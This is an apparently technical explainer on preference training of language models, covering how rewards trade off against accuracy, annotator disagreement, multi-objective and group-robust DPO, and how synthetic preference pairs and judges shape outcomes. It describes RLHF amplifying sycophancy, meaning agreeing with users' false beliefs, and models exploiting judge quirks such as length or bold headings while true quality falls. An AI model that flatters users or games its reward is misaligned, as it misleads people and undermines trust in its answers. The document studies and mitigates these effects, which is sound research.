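Let $g(x,y)$ be any other measure of an answer, such as its accuracy. Its average changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] = \sum_y \pi_\lambda(y \mid x)\,g(x,y)\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g, r).$$

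Accuracy therefore rises when higher-reward answers tend to be more accurate, and falls when they tend to be less accurate. The covariance between reward and accuracy is taken under the current policy, so its sign can change as the policy changes. In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) states the rule in this form and notes that the reward can keep rising while true value falls.

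If $g$ is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so the average reward never falls as $\lambda$ grows. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence from the reference model grows at a rate of $\lambda$ times the same variance.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is thorough and confident but contains errors, B is plainer and mostly right, and C is poor in every way. Their reference probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and their accuracies are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1.

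| $\lambda$ | Beta | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward | Average accuracy | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.534 | 0.393 | 0.072 | 1.46 | 0.682 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.907 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 1.91 | 0.626 | −0.022 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.00 | 0.600 | 0.000 |

A gains probability throughout. At the start it gains only from C, because B's reward equals the average. Each 0.01 of probability that moves from C to A adds 0.005 to the average accuracy. As the average reward rises above 1, B loses probability too, and each 0.01 that moves from B to A subtracts 0.003. The two effects balance when $\lambda$ is about 0.98. Beyond that point there is little of C left to replace, and accuracy falls towards A's accuracy of 0.6, dropping below its starting value once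 $\lambda$ passes 3.04. At the usual beta of 0.1, a perfectly trained model would give answer A almost every time.

The judge in this example may have taken accuracy into account. The rewards equal each answer's accuracy plus a presentation score of 1.4 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.1 for C. Training on a label that includes a goal can still lower the score on that goal if another goal in the label favours the opposite answers more strongly.

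The same algebra gives the total change from the reference model, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g, e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}.$$

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, it rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make it rise even if correcting answers have the higher average, because each answer is weighted by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation. The change is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user. A reference model that almost always corrects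 the user therefore changes little under moderate optimisation.

A developer can use this to run a check before training that takes little compute. They sample several answers per prompt from the SFT model, score each one for reward and for the second goal, and calculate the covariance within each prompt. Pooling answers from different prompts would be misleading, because easy questions may get both high rewards and accurate answers even if the judge prefers the less accurate answer to every question. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the gap in reward between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them predicted which way behaviour moved.

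The check predicts only whether average acceptability rises or falls at first. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the reference model gives two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward combines acceptability with a spurious score that favours the third answer, which therefore gets the highest reward. Because the third answer is so rare, reward and acceptability are still positively correlated under the reference model. Average acceptability starts at 0.743 and improves at first, but falls to 0.4 in the limit, where the model always gives the third answer. A developer who sampled ten answers from the reference model would have about an 82% chance of never seeing the third answer.

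### What a single reward recovers when annotators disagree

So far we have assumed one judge with one set of rewards. In most preference data, the labels come from many people or from several sets of instructions, and the model's input does not identify the source of each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input.

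One of their examples is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and including the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of them but raises it by 20 points for each of the others. Including it would then raise average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but the labels record only that 80% of users prefer to leave it out. If these are the only two answers, the fitted reward is higher for the one without the grant by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. With beta at 0.1, DPO multiplies that answer's probability relative to the other's by $4^{10}$, about a million, so a model that had mentioned the grant half the time would almost never mention it.

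With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate, freely adjustable reward for each answer.

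The Borda count can rank one answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 50% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, 10% rank them X, Z, Y, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X is the favourite of 60% of annotators and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But Y beats Z 90% of the time, so Y wins 65% of its comparisons on average, while X wins 60%. The fitted reward therefore ranks Y first. With beta at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, DPO would make Y about 4 times as likely as X. If annotators had compared only X and Y, DPO would have made X about 58 times as likely as Y.

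If individual tastes vary around the average independently and in the same way for every answer, the fitted reward still ranks the answers by average satisfaction. Disagreement can distort the ranking when some answers divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons whose context is hidden, however many labels it has. They add that annotators who understand the system may gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

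The main experiment used Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together. To measure safety, they counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

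| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model balances the two kinds of label in a way nobody chose. It errs on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts, partly because the labels are mixed and a harmful answer can win on helpfulness. The team then trained models that output a range of possible rewards for each answer, a method they call distributional preference learning. Observed features explained 53% of the variation in reward when the labels were mixed, against 89% and 77% for the separate sets, so the method detected the mixture without being told which label was which. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the better version, with 66.2% agreement on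 helpfulness. The team tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

### How large the loss can be

Two groups of researchers have put lower bounds on the harm that a single reward can do. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, compare the policy trained on everyone's labels with the policy that would suit one group best, and measure the difference by that group's own version of the RLHF objective. They prove that the gap is at least

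$$\frac{c}{\beta^2}\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the labels, $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups, and $c$ collects constants that describe the model. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual, and as beta falls. It assumes that each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in a fixed set of bounded features, and that labels are unlimited. The outline of the proof squares the difference between the two rewards, but the final bound does not square $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, so its direction is more secure than its exact form.

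In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. A reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was twice as large, this fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing, even though the second group was still a third of the annotators. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 42.0% for the second group and 71.6% for the first.

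*Distortion of AI Alignment* asks how much average satisfaction a method can lose across all users. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could have been twice as satisfied on average. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and follows a Bradley–Terry model whose sharpness $s$ says how reliably people choose the answer they like better. (The paper writes $\beta$ for this quantity, which is unrelated to DPO's beta.) The main bounds hold for unlimited comparisons:

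- **Any method, with one comparison per user:** the distortion is at least $\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$, which is close to $s/2$ when $s$ is large.
- **RLHF and DPO without a KL limit:** the distortion is at least about $s$ when $s$ is large, and at most the square of the bound above.
- **RLHF and DPO with a KL limit:** the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. It has no upper limit at all if the data can favour particular pairs of answers.

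The first bound exists because labels understate strong preferences. In an example with $s = 5$, 5% of users value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 95% value that answer at 0 and the others at about 0.02. A user in the minority picks their favourite 99% of the time, only twice as often as someone with no preference would. The majority's slight preference for the other answers cancels this out, so every comparison splits 50–50. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.05, about 2.5 times that of any other answer, but it can't be identified from the labels.

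The exponential bound depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference model. Nearly all comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference model almost never gives and that the policy cannot learn to give within the KL limit. The policy therefore has to choose between two other answers that annotators rarely compared with each other, and the reward may rank them wrongly. It is an open question whether the loss can be as severe when the pairs come from the reference model itself. This is one argument for on-policy pairs.

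One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the limit would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than fitting a single reward. These bounds describe worst cases, and distortion on ordinary data may be much lower.

### Separate labels and multi-objective DPO

The simplest way to stop a label from mixing goals is to ask for one label per goal. Annotators then have to make more judgements on each pair, and the developer still has to decide how much each goal should count. But that decision becomes explicit, and the developer can change it without collecting new data.

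Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, adapted DPO to such labels. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), aims for the combined reward $w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$. It first trains an ordinary reward model for goal 2, and then trains the policy on the labels for goal 1 with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{w} - \frac{1-w}{w}\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)\right).$$

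The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ now stands for the combined reward. Subtracting goal 2's share and dividing by $w$ leaves the reward for goal 1, which is what the labels describe. If the goals have equal weight, and the chosen answer is ahead by 1 on helpfulness but behind by 3 on safety, the combined difference is $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$. The policy therefore learns to favour the rejected answer, even though that answer was labelled less helpful.

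A more obvious method is to mix the two sets of labels and add up their DPO losses. This averages the probabilities of winning instead of the rewards. In the same example, the chosen answer wins 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 5% on safety. The average is 39%, which corresponds to a reward difference of only −0.45. Mixing the labels therefore loses much of the strong safety preference, just as it loses a minority's strong preferences when annotators disagree.

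Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, training a model for each of six weightings of the two. When two known reward models supplied the labels, MODPO gave a consistently better trade-off than adding the losses or merging two separately trained models. It did at least as well as RLHF with a combined reward, although RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. For the task of answering questions from a supplied text, MODPO took 9.4 GPU hours and RLHF took 34.0.

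The second reward model takes extra work, but developers can reuse it for every weighting. Its errors also pass directly into the policy. The experiments used automatic evaluators and at most three goals. A weighted sum also assumes that enough helpfulness can make up for danger, but some people may regard a dangerous answer as unacceptable however helpful it is.

### Protecting the worst-served group

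When the problem is disagreement between groups of people, a developer can train for the group that the model serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the largest loss of any group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the pairs from group $g$. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses as training goes on, and scales the updates accordingly. The prompt also states the group, so the model can learn to answer different groups differently.

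One test of group-robust training used a survey of global opinions, with respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with a squared-loss variant of DPO. The chosen answer was the most popular option in a country, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. Over five runs, the group-robust version lowered the highest loss of any country, raised the lowest accuracy, and narrowed the gap between countries.

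The method needs a group label for every pair, and focusing on the worst case can lower average performance. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant advantage when groups were similar in size and difficulty. A group's loss can also be high because its labels are close to random. In that case, no model can bring the loss much below 0.69, and the algorithm will keep adding weight to labels that offer little for the model to learn from.

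Chakraborty and colleagues protect minorities without group labels, but their method needs to know which annotator gave each label. It sorts annotators into clusters, trains a reward model for each, and uses PPO to improve the policy for whichever cluster it serves worst. In three simulated pairs of groups, GPT-4 preferred the new model to the original for the smaller group in 56% to 60% of comparisons. Models trained on a single reward with a ten-to-one mix of the two groups won 45% to 46%. The larger groups did about as well under either method. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the agreement across the three pairs is better evidence than any one gap. The method requires several reward models and a full reinforcement learning stage.

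*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) goes further by allowing groups to overlap, as age groups and professions do. Its algorithm learns a policy for each group and gives each user a mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to. With enough data, every group gets the best distortion bound that any method can guarantee for a whole population. A group whose members share a favourite answer can approach a distortion of 1, the best possible value.

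The team tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the method, 1.28 with Nash learning on the whole population, and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Learning from everyone's preferences therefore served that group worse than random choice did. The method has to know a user's groups when it answers, and so far the team has tested it only on choices from a short, fixed list.

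### Setting a floor for the second goal

Sometimes a developer has one main goal and wants only to stop another from getting worse. They can then maximise the reward on condition that the average of $g$ stays above a chosen floor. The best policy has the same form as before, with a bonus for the second goal:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda\left(r(x,y) + \mu\,g(x,y)\right)}.$$

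The multiplier $\mu$ is zero if the policy already meets the floor, and otherwise just large enough for the policy to reach it. Shapira and colleagues derive a policy of this kind for sycophancy. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the original model, theirs is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. Subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward gives this policy.

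In the example with answers A, B and C, suppose the developer keeps $\lambda$ at 3 but requires an average accuracy of 0.75. This takes a $\mu$ of about 2.56, and the policy gives A and B half the time each. Average reward falls from 1.91 to 1.50. Weakening the optimisation to $\lambda = 1$ would have given a reward of 1.46 and an accuracy of only 0.68, so requiring a minimum accuracy gives better results on both measures. A larger beta limits every change to the policy, including the good ones, while the bonus acts only where the two goals conflict.

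In DPO, the bonus would enter the loss as a margin term like the one in MODPO. The developer needs a reliable score for the second goal on every training pair, and probably several training runs to find the right $\mu$. The average score can meet the floor even if scores for some kinds of prompt are well below it, so a safety requirement may need a separate floor for each kind.

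## Building the synthetic pairs

A label can only record a difference between the two answers the judge compares. Developers who build their own pairs therefore decide much of what the trained model will learn from DPO when they choose the prompts and the models that answer them, before any judge sees the data.

### Prompts

Training on one kind of prompt can weaken abilities that those prompts don't require. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained the same models on each of five public preference datasets. Training on the one that contains only programming tasks raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's HumanEval score from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its scores on ARC (school science questions) from 55.0% to 45.1%, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending to a passage) from 60.4% to 53.4%, and MMLU from 62.3% to 60.0%. A Qwen model of similar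 size gained almost as much on HumanEval, but its scores on the other three tests rose slightly, so a result for one family of models may not carry over to another.

For a general assistant, developers want prompts that vary in task, topic and form. NVIDIA had a model list broad topics and then subtopics, and the team added its own to make about 3,000. The model wrote questions and writing tasks on these topics, then rewrote the questions because they were too short. It worked from 17,000 keywords for maths and 12,000 for programming. Some prompts included an instruction that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs. NVIDIA also used real users' prompts from a public collection. It removed those flagged as possibly unsafe from the SFT data but kept them for preference training, so that the model being trained could learn to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

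Synthetic prompts tend to be easier than real ones. When one model answered both kinds, NVIDIA's reward model rated its answers to the synthetic prompts as more helpful on average. In most of the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, chosen answers also scored higher when the prompt was clear and well written. A filter that keeps only high-scoring answers may therefore throw out the harder, messier prompts that users write.

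Developers can get more pairs from each prompt by sampling more answers, but the extra pairs may add little. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The chosen answer was Shakespeare's text and the rejected answer was the model's attempt. With one pair for each of 65 sonnets, a score measuring overlap with the original rose by 0.28 points over SFT. With five pairs per sonnet (325 pairs), the score never rose above its starting value. This is weak evidence, because repeating the test with a different random seed also typically moved the score by about 0.28 points.

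### Who writes the answers

The answers can come from the model in training, from other models or from people. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these sources. They ran the same SFT on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven sets of pairs from the same 10,000 prompts and ran DPO on every model with every set, using a beta of 0.1 and three passes through the data.

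In three of the sets, the rejected answer was always the model's own. The chosen answer was, depending on the set, the one marked as better in the original dataset, one from GPT-4o, or one from a larger open model. In another three, a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. These were written by the model being trained, by all six models, or by a pool of eleven that added GPT-4o and four larger models. The last set kept the original pairs and labels.

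Wang and colleagues ran this procedure twice, once with general prompts and once with safety prompts. They gave the models trained on general prompts five multiple-choice tests, and the models trained on safety prompts 100 harmful requests, such as one for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o graded each response to a harmful request from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the percentage of responses that received a 5, with an average over the six models.

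| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model's over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best over worst from six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
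| Best over worst from eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs with human labels | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best over worst of the model's own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of up to 5 points, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But self-generated pairs gave the lowest figure for all six models, and the three sets that always rejected the model's own answer gave the three highest. Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data led to the same conclusion. The results don't include the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made them less safe or only failed to make them safer.

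Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to mixing answers from different models, but the labelling rule may matter more. The pools of six and eleven models did about as well as the original human labels. The sets in the first and sixth rows differ only in their rejected answers, yet harmful compliance averages 57% for one and 26% for the other. In the three worst sets, nobody compared the two answers before labelling them, so even if the model had properly refused a harmful request, its refusal was still labelled the worse answer.

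A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to show how much damage this could do. If the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time and answers it 10% of the time, while a stronger model refuses 80% of the time and otherwise gives a careful, harmless answer. If the stronger model's responses are paired as chosen against the reference model's own, an answer's odds of being the chosen response are $(0.2/0.1)/(0.8/0.9) = 2.25$ times a refusal's. At a beta of 0.1, DPO raises this ratio to the tenth power, about 3,300, and the trained model would answer more than 99%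 of the time. It may well lack the stronger model's ability to answer safely. Real training stops far short of this limit, and Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the effect could occur even if GPT-4o gave no bad answers and only refused slightly less often than the reference model.

A cruder measure of safety, which counts a response as harmful unless it contains a stock phrase of refusal, gives a different ranking. By this measure, training on answers from the pool of eleven models was safest for five of the six models and tied for safest for the sixth. When Mistral v0.3 was trained on its own answers, the keyword measure counted 68% of its responses as harmful, while GPT-4o counted 3%. The self-trained models probably refused without using the stock phrases, so GPT-4o's grading is the better guide.

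### Effects on general tests

The tables in *More is Less* don't show the improvement on general tasks that its abstract attributes to using answers from several models. For each of the six models, the average over the five general tests varied by no more than two points between the seven sets, and Wang and colleagues call the methods comparable in the main text.

The averages hide some large differences. These are the scores for Mistral-7B-v0.3, in per cent:

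| Pairs | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45 | 56 | 47 | 39 | 67 | 51 |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 43 | 55 | 37 | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| Best over worst of the model's own | 45 | 56 | 43 | 39 | 68 | 50 |

For Mistral v0.3, using GPT-4o's answers instead of the original pairs raised TruthfulQA by 11 points and lowered MMLU by 10, and the average barely moved. Both changes are much larger than the noise, but this model was an extreme case. For the other five models, the same switch lowered MMLU by at most 2 points and changed TruthfulQA by between −2 and +6.

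All six models also scored 4 to 11 points lower on TruthfulQA when trained on pairs built from their own answers than on pairs built from GPT-4o's. Self-generated pairs worked best for safety prompts but were among the worst for truthfulness on general prompts. A developer could use different sources for different kinds of prompt, but the experiment didn't include a model trained on such a mixture.

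### The linear-separability test

When the pairs had GPT-4o's answers as chosen and the model's own as rejected, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. With self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models trained on GPT-4o's answers had learned a shortcut, using some superficial feature to tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

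To look for one, they trained a linear classifier, which describes an answer by a list of numerical features $\phi(y)$, multiplies each feature by a weight, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(y) = \sigma\big(w^\top \phi(y) + b\big).$$

The training target is 1 for chosen answers and 0 for rejected ones. If such a simple rule can separate them, DPO can rank every pair correctly in the same way, by making the implicit reward proportional to $w^\top\phi(y)$ and increasing the multiplier. The loss then approaches zero whether or not the feature is related to safety.

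The classifier's scores for the GPT-4o pairs clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap, while its scores for self-generated pairs overlapped much more. Across all the models and datasets, harmful compliance was high where the classifier's loss was very low, and lowest where the loss was moderate. It was higher again where the classifier could hardly separate the answers, perhaps because the answers differed too little in safety or had contradictory labels. Very similar answers can also cause likelihood displacement.

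The test takes little compute, and a developer could run it before training. The evidence that separability causes unsafe behaviour is weaker, because the most separable pairs were also those that always rejected the model's own answer. Training on human-chosen answers paired with the model's own had led to 51% harmful compliance, and Wang and colleagues tried to remove three possible shortcuts from that set. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers gave 49%, stripping leftover formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal grades for relevance gave 53%. With only 100 requests, each of these changes could be noise. None of the three would have fixed the problem if it came from labelling good refusals as rejected.

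### Who labels the answers

NVIDIA used the most objective label available for each prompt. For maths problems with known solutions, the correct answer became the chosen one and an incorrect answer the rejected one. A program checked answers to prompts with precise instructions. For everything else, the team at first asked a language model which of two answers was better. It asked twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and kept the pair only if both verdicts agreed.

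NVIDIA later switched from a prompted language model to its own reward model, trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. It did so because of results on RewardBench, a test that uses answer pairs where the better answer is known. On the "Chat-Hard" pairs, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the prompted language model 54%, little better than guessing. The reward model grades helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately and then combines the grades. NVIDIA found that separate grades made it easier to distinguish helpfulness from length.

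That comparison depends heavily on which language model is the judge. NVIDIA doesn't name the one that scored 54%, and in its own table GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models score between 60% and 81% on the same pairs. The reward model also scored lower than most of its rivals on RewardBench's older datasets, at 67% against 71% to 78%. NVIDIA thinks this is because its model, unlike others, had not trained on data from those sets. A developer choosing a judge would do better to test it on a few hundred pairs like the ones it will label.

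Random errors weaken the learned preference but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is right more often than not. If a judge picks the better answer 54% of the time and its errors are independent, the fitted reward is still higher for that answer, by $\log(0.54/0.46) = 0.16$. At a beta of 0.1, DPO would multiply the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse answer's by about five. Errors that follow a pattern are more serious because more data reinforces them.

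*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes a way to build preference pairs without a judge. It pairs answers from two models of the same family and always labels the larger model's answer as chosen. This size rule agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of pairs. Over eleven tests, models trained on the size rule's labels averaged 63.4%, and those trained on GPT-4o's averaged 62.9%. Some individual scores differed more. GPT-4o's labels led to a higher TruthfulQA score (62.4% against 57.7%), and the size rule led to a higher MATH score (42.6% against 40.6%).

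This differs from the use of model size that failed in *More is Less* because neither answer came from the model being trained. DPO was therefore not lowering the probability of that model's own refusals.

### How a judge's habits become the lesson

Another experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how far DPO can amplify a single rewarded feature, in this case the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer.

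| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings, as in its examples. DPO instead pushed it towards more headings until nearly every word was a heading, although no answer in the DPO data had more than three. A judge that slightly favours headings, lists or long answers could start the same process without anyone intending it.

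Length is the best-documented case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Park and colleagues, who found that DPO exaggerates a preference for long answers in its training data. The answers kept getting longer throughout training, but beyond a certain point the extra length did not help them win more comparisons.

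Rafailov and colleagues then measured how much of the implicit reward length alone could explain. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, had them write summaries for new posts, and fitted the line

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the summary and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length leaves unexplained. Length explained much more of the variation in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when the model had to stay close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

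This complicates the usual advice to raise beta when a model starts to overfit. A higher beta limits how much the model changes, but length may account for a larger share of that change. Adding a length penalty to the loss raised the length-corrected win rate, but quality still declined as the model moved further from the reference model, possibly more than without the penalty.

A judge may also favour answers written by itself or by related models. Training would pass this bias to the policy in the same way and inflate its scores from related judges. The bias cannot explain the main result of *More is Less*, where GPT-4o rated responses from models trained on its own answers among the most harmful. A simple precaution is to test with judges from a model family unrelated to the one used for labelling.

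Labels from different judges often conflict. Djuhera and colleagues scored the answers in the five public datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the programming set, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot. A disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, and in some of these pairs the two answers are nearly equal in quality.

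### Good answers or wide gaps

A developer with scored candidate answers has two obvious ways to choose pairs. One is to look for the best possible chosen answers, and the other is to look for a clear difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Research on the two gives conflicting advice, even though Pan and colleagues and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* both started from the same model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama after the SFT stage of the Tülu 3 project.

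Pan and colleagues graded answers with a reward model, then separately varied the quality of the chosen answers and the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Poor chosen answers could also lower other scores. On one set of prompts, training the model to prefer the second-worst of five answers to the worst raised AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 15.2% but lowered IFEval from 74.3% to 66.5%. Training it to prefer the best answer to the worst raised AlpacaEval 2 to 20.9% but still lowered IFEval by 2 points.

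*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that the difference between the two answers in a pair can improve a model even when both are worse than what it already writes. The Tülu 3 project had used large models to write its preference data and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade it. The new recipe took its chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and its rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and generating them took about 6% as much computation as Tülu 3's data. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over eleven tests from 57.2% to 63.4%, compared with 63.0% for the Tülu 3 data. When the chosen answers came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was 11 points weaker than the model being trained, the average still rose to 59.3%.

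The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Scores rose with the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped only until they were about as good as the trained model's own. Scores fell for two pairings, which set the 72-billion-parameter model against the 32- and 14-billion ones. In these cases, the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Even the rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own, so the model may have been learning to avoid good behaviour.

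A theorem in the same paper explains why weak pairs can work, using a far simpler learner than a language model. A linear classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of that angle for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, and its own cosine improves, at first, in proportion to

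$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle.$$

Here $e_0$ is the student's error, the part of its parameters that points away from the ideal, and $e_\Delta$ is the corresponding part of the difference between the teachers. The first term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, even if both are bad. The second term is usually tiny because unrelated errors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With cosines of 0.8 for the student and 0.5 and 0.3 for the teachers, the first term is 0.072. In 10,000 dimensions, the second would typically be about 0.006.

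The second term matters when the errors are related. For example, if the larger teacher writes longer answers than the smaller one, and the student's answers are already too long, training will make that fault worse. The theorem assumes a simpler loss with no reference model, so it does not cover DPO.

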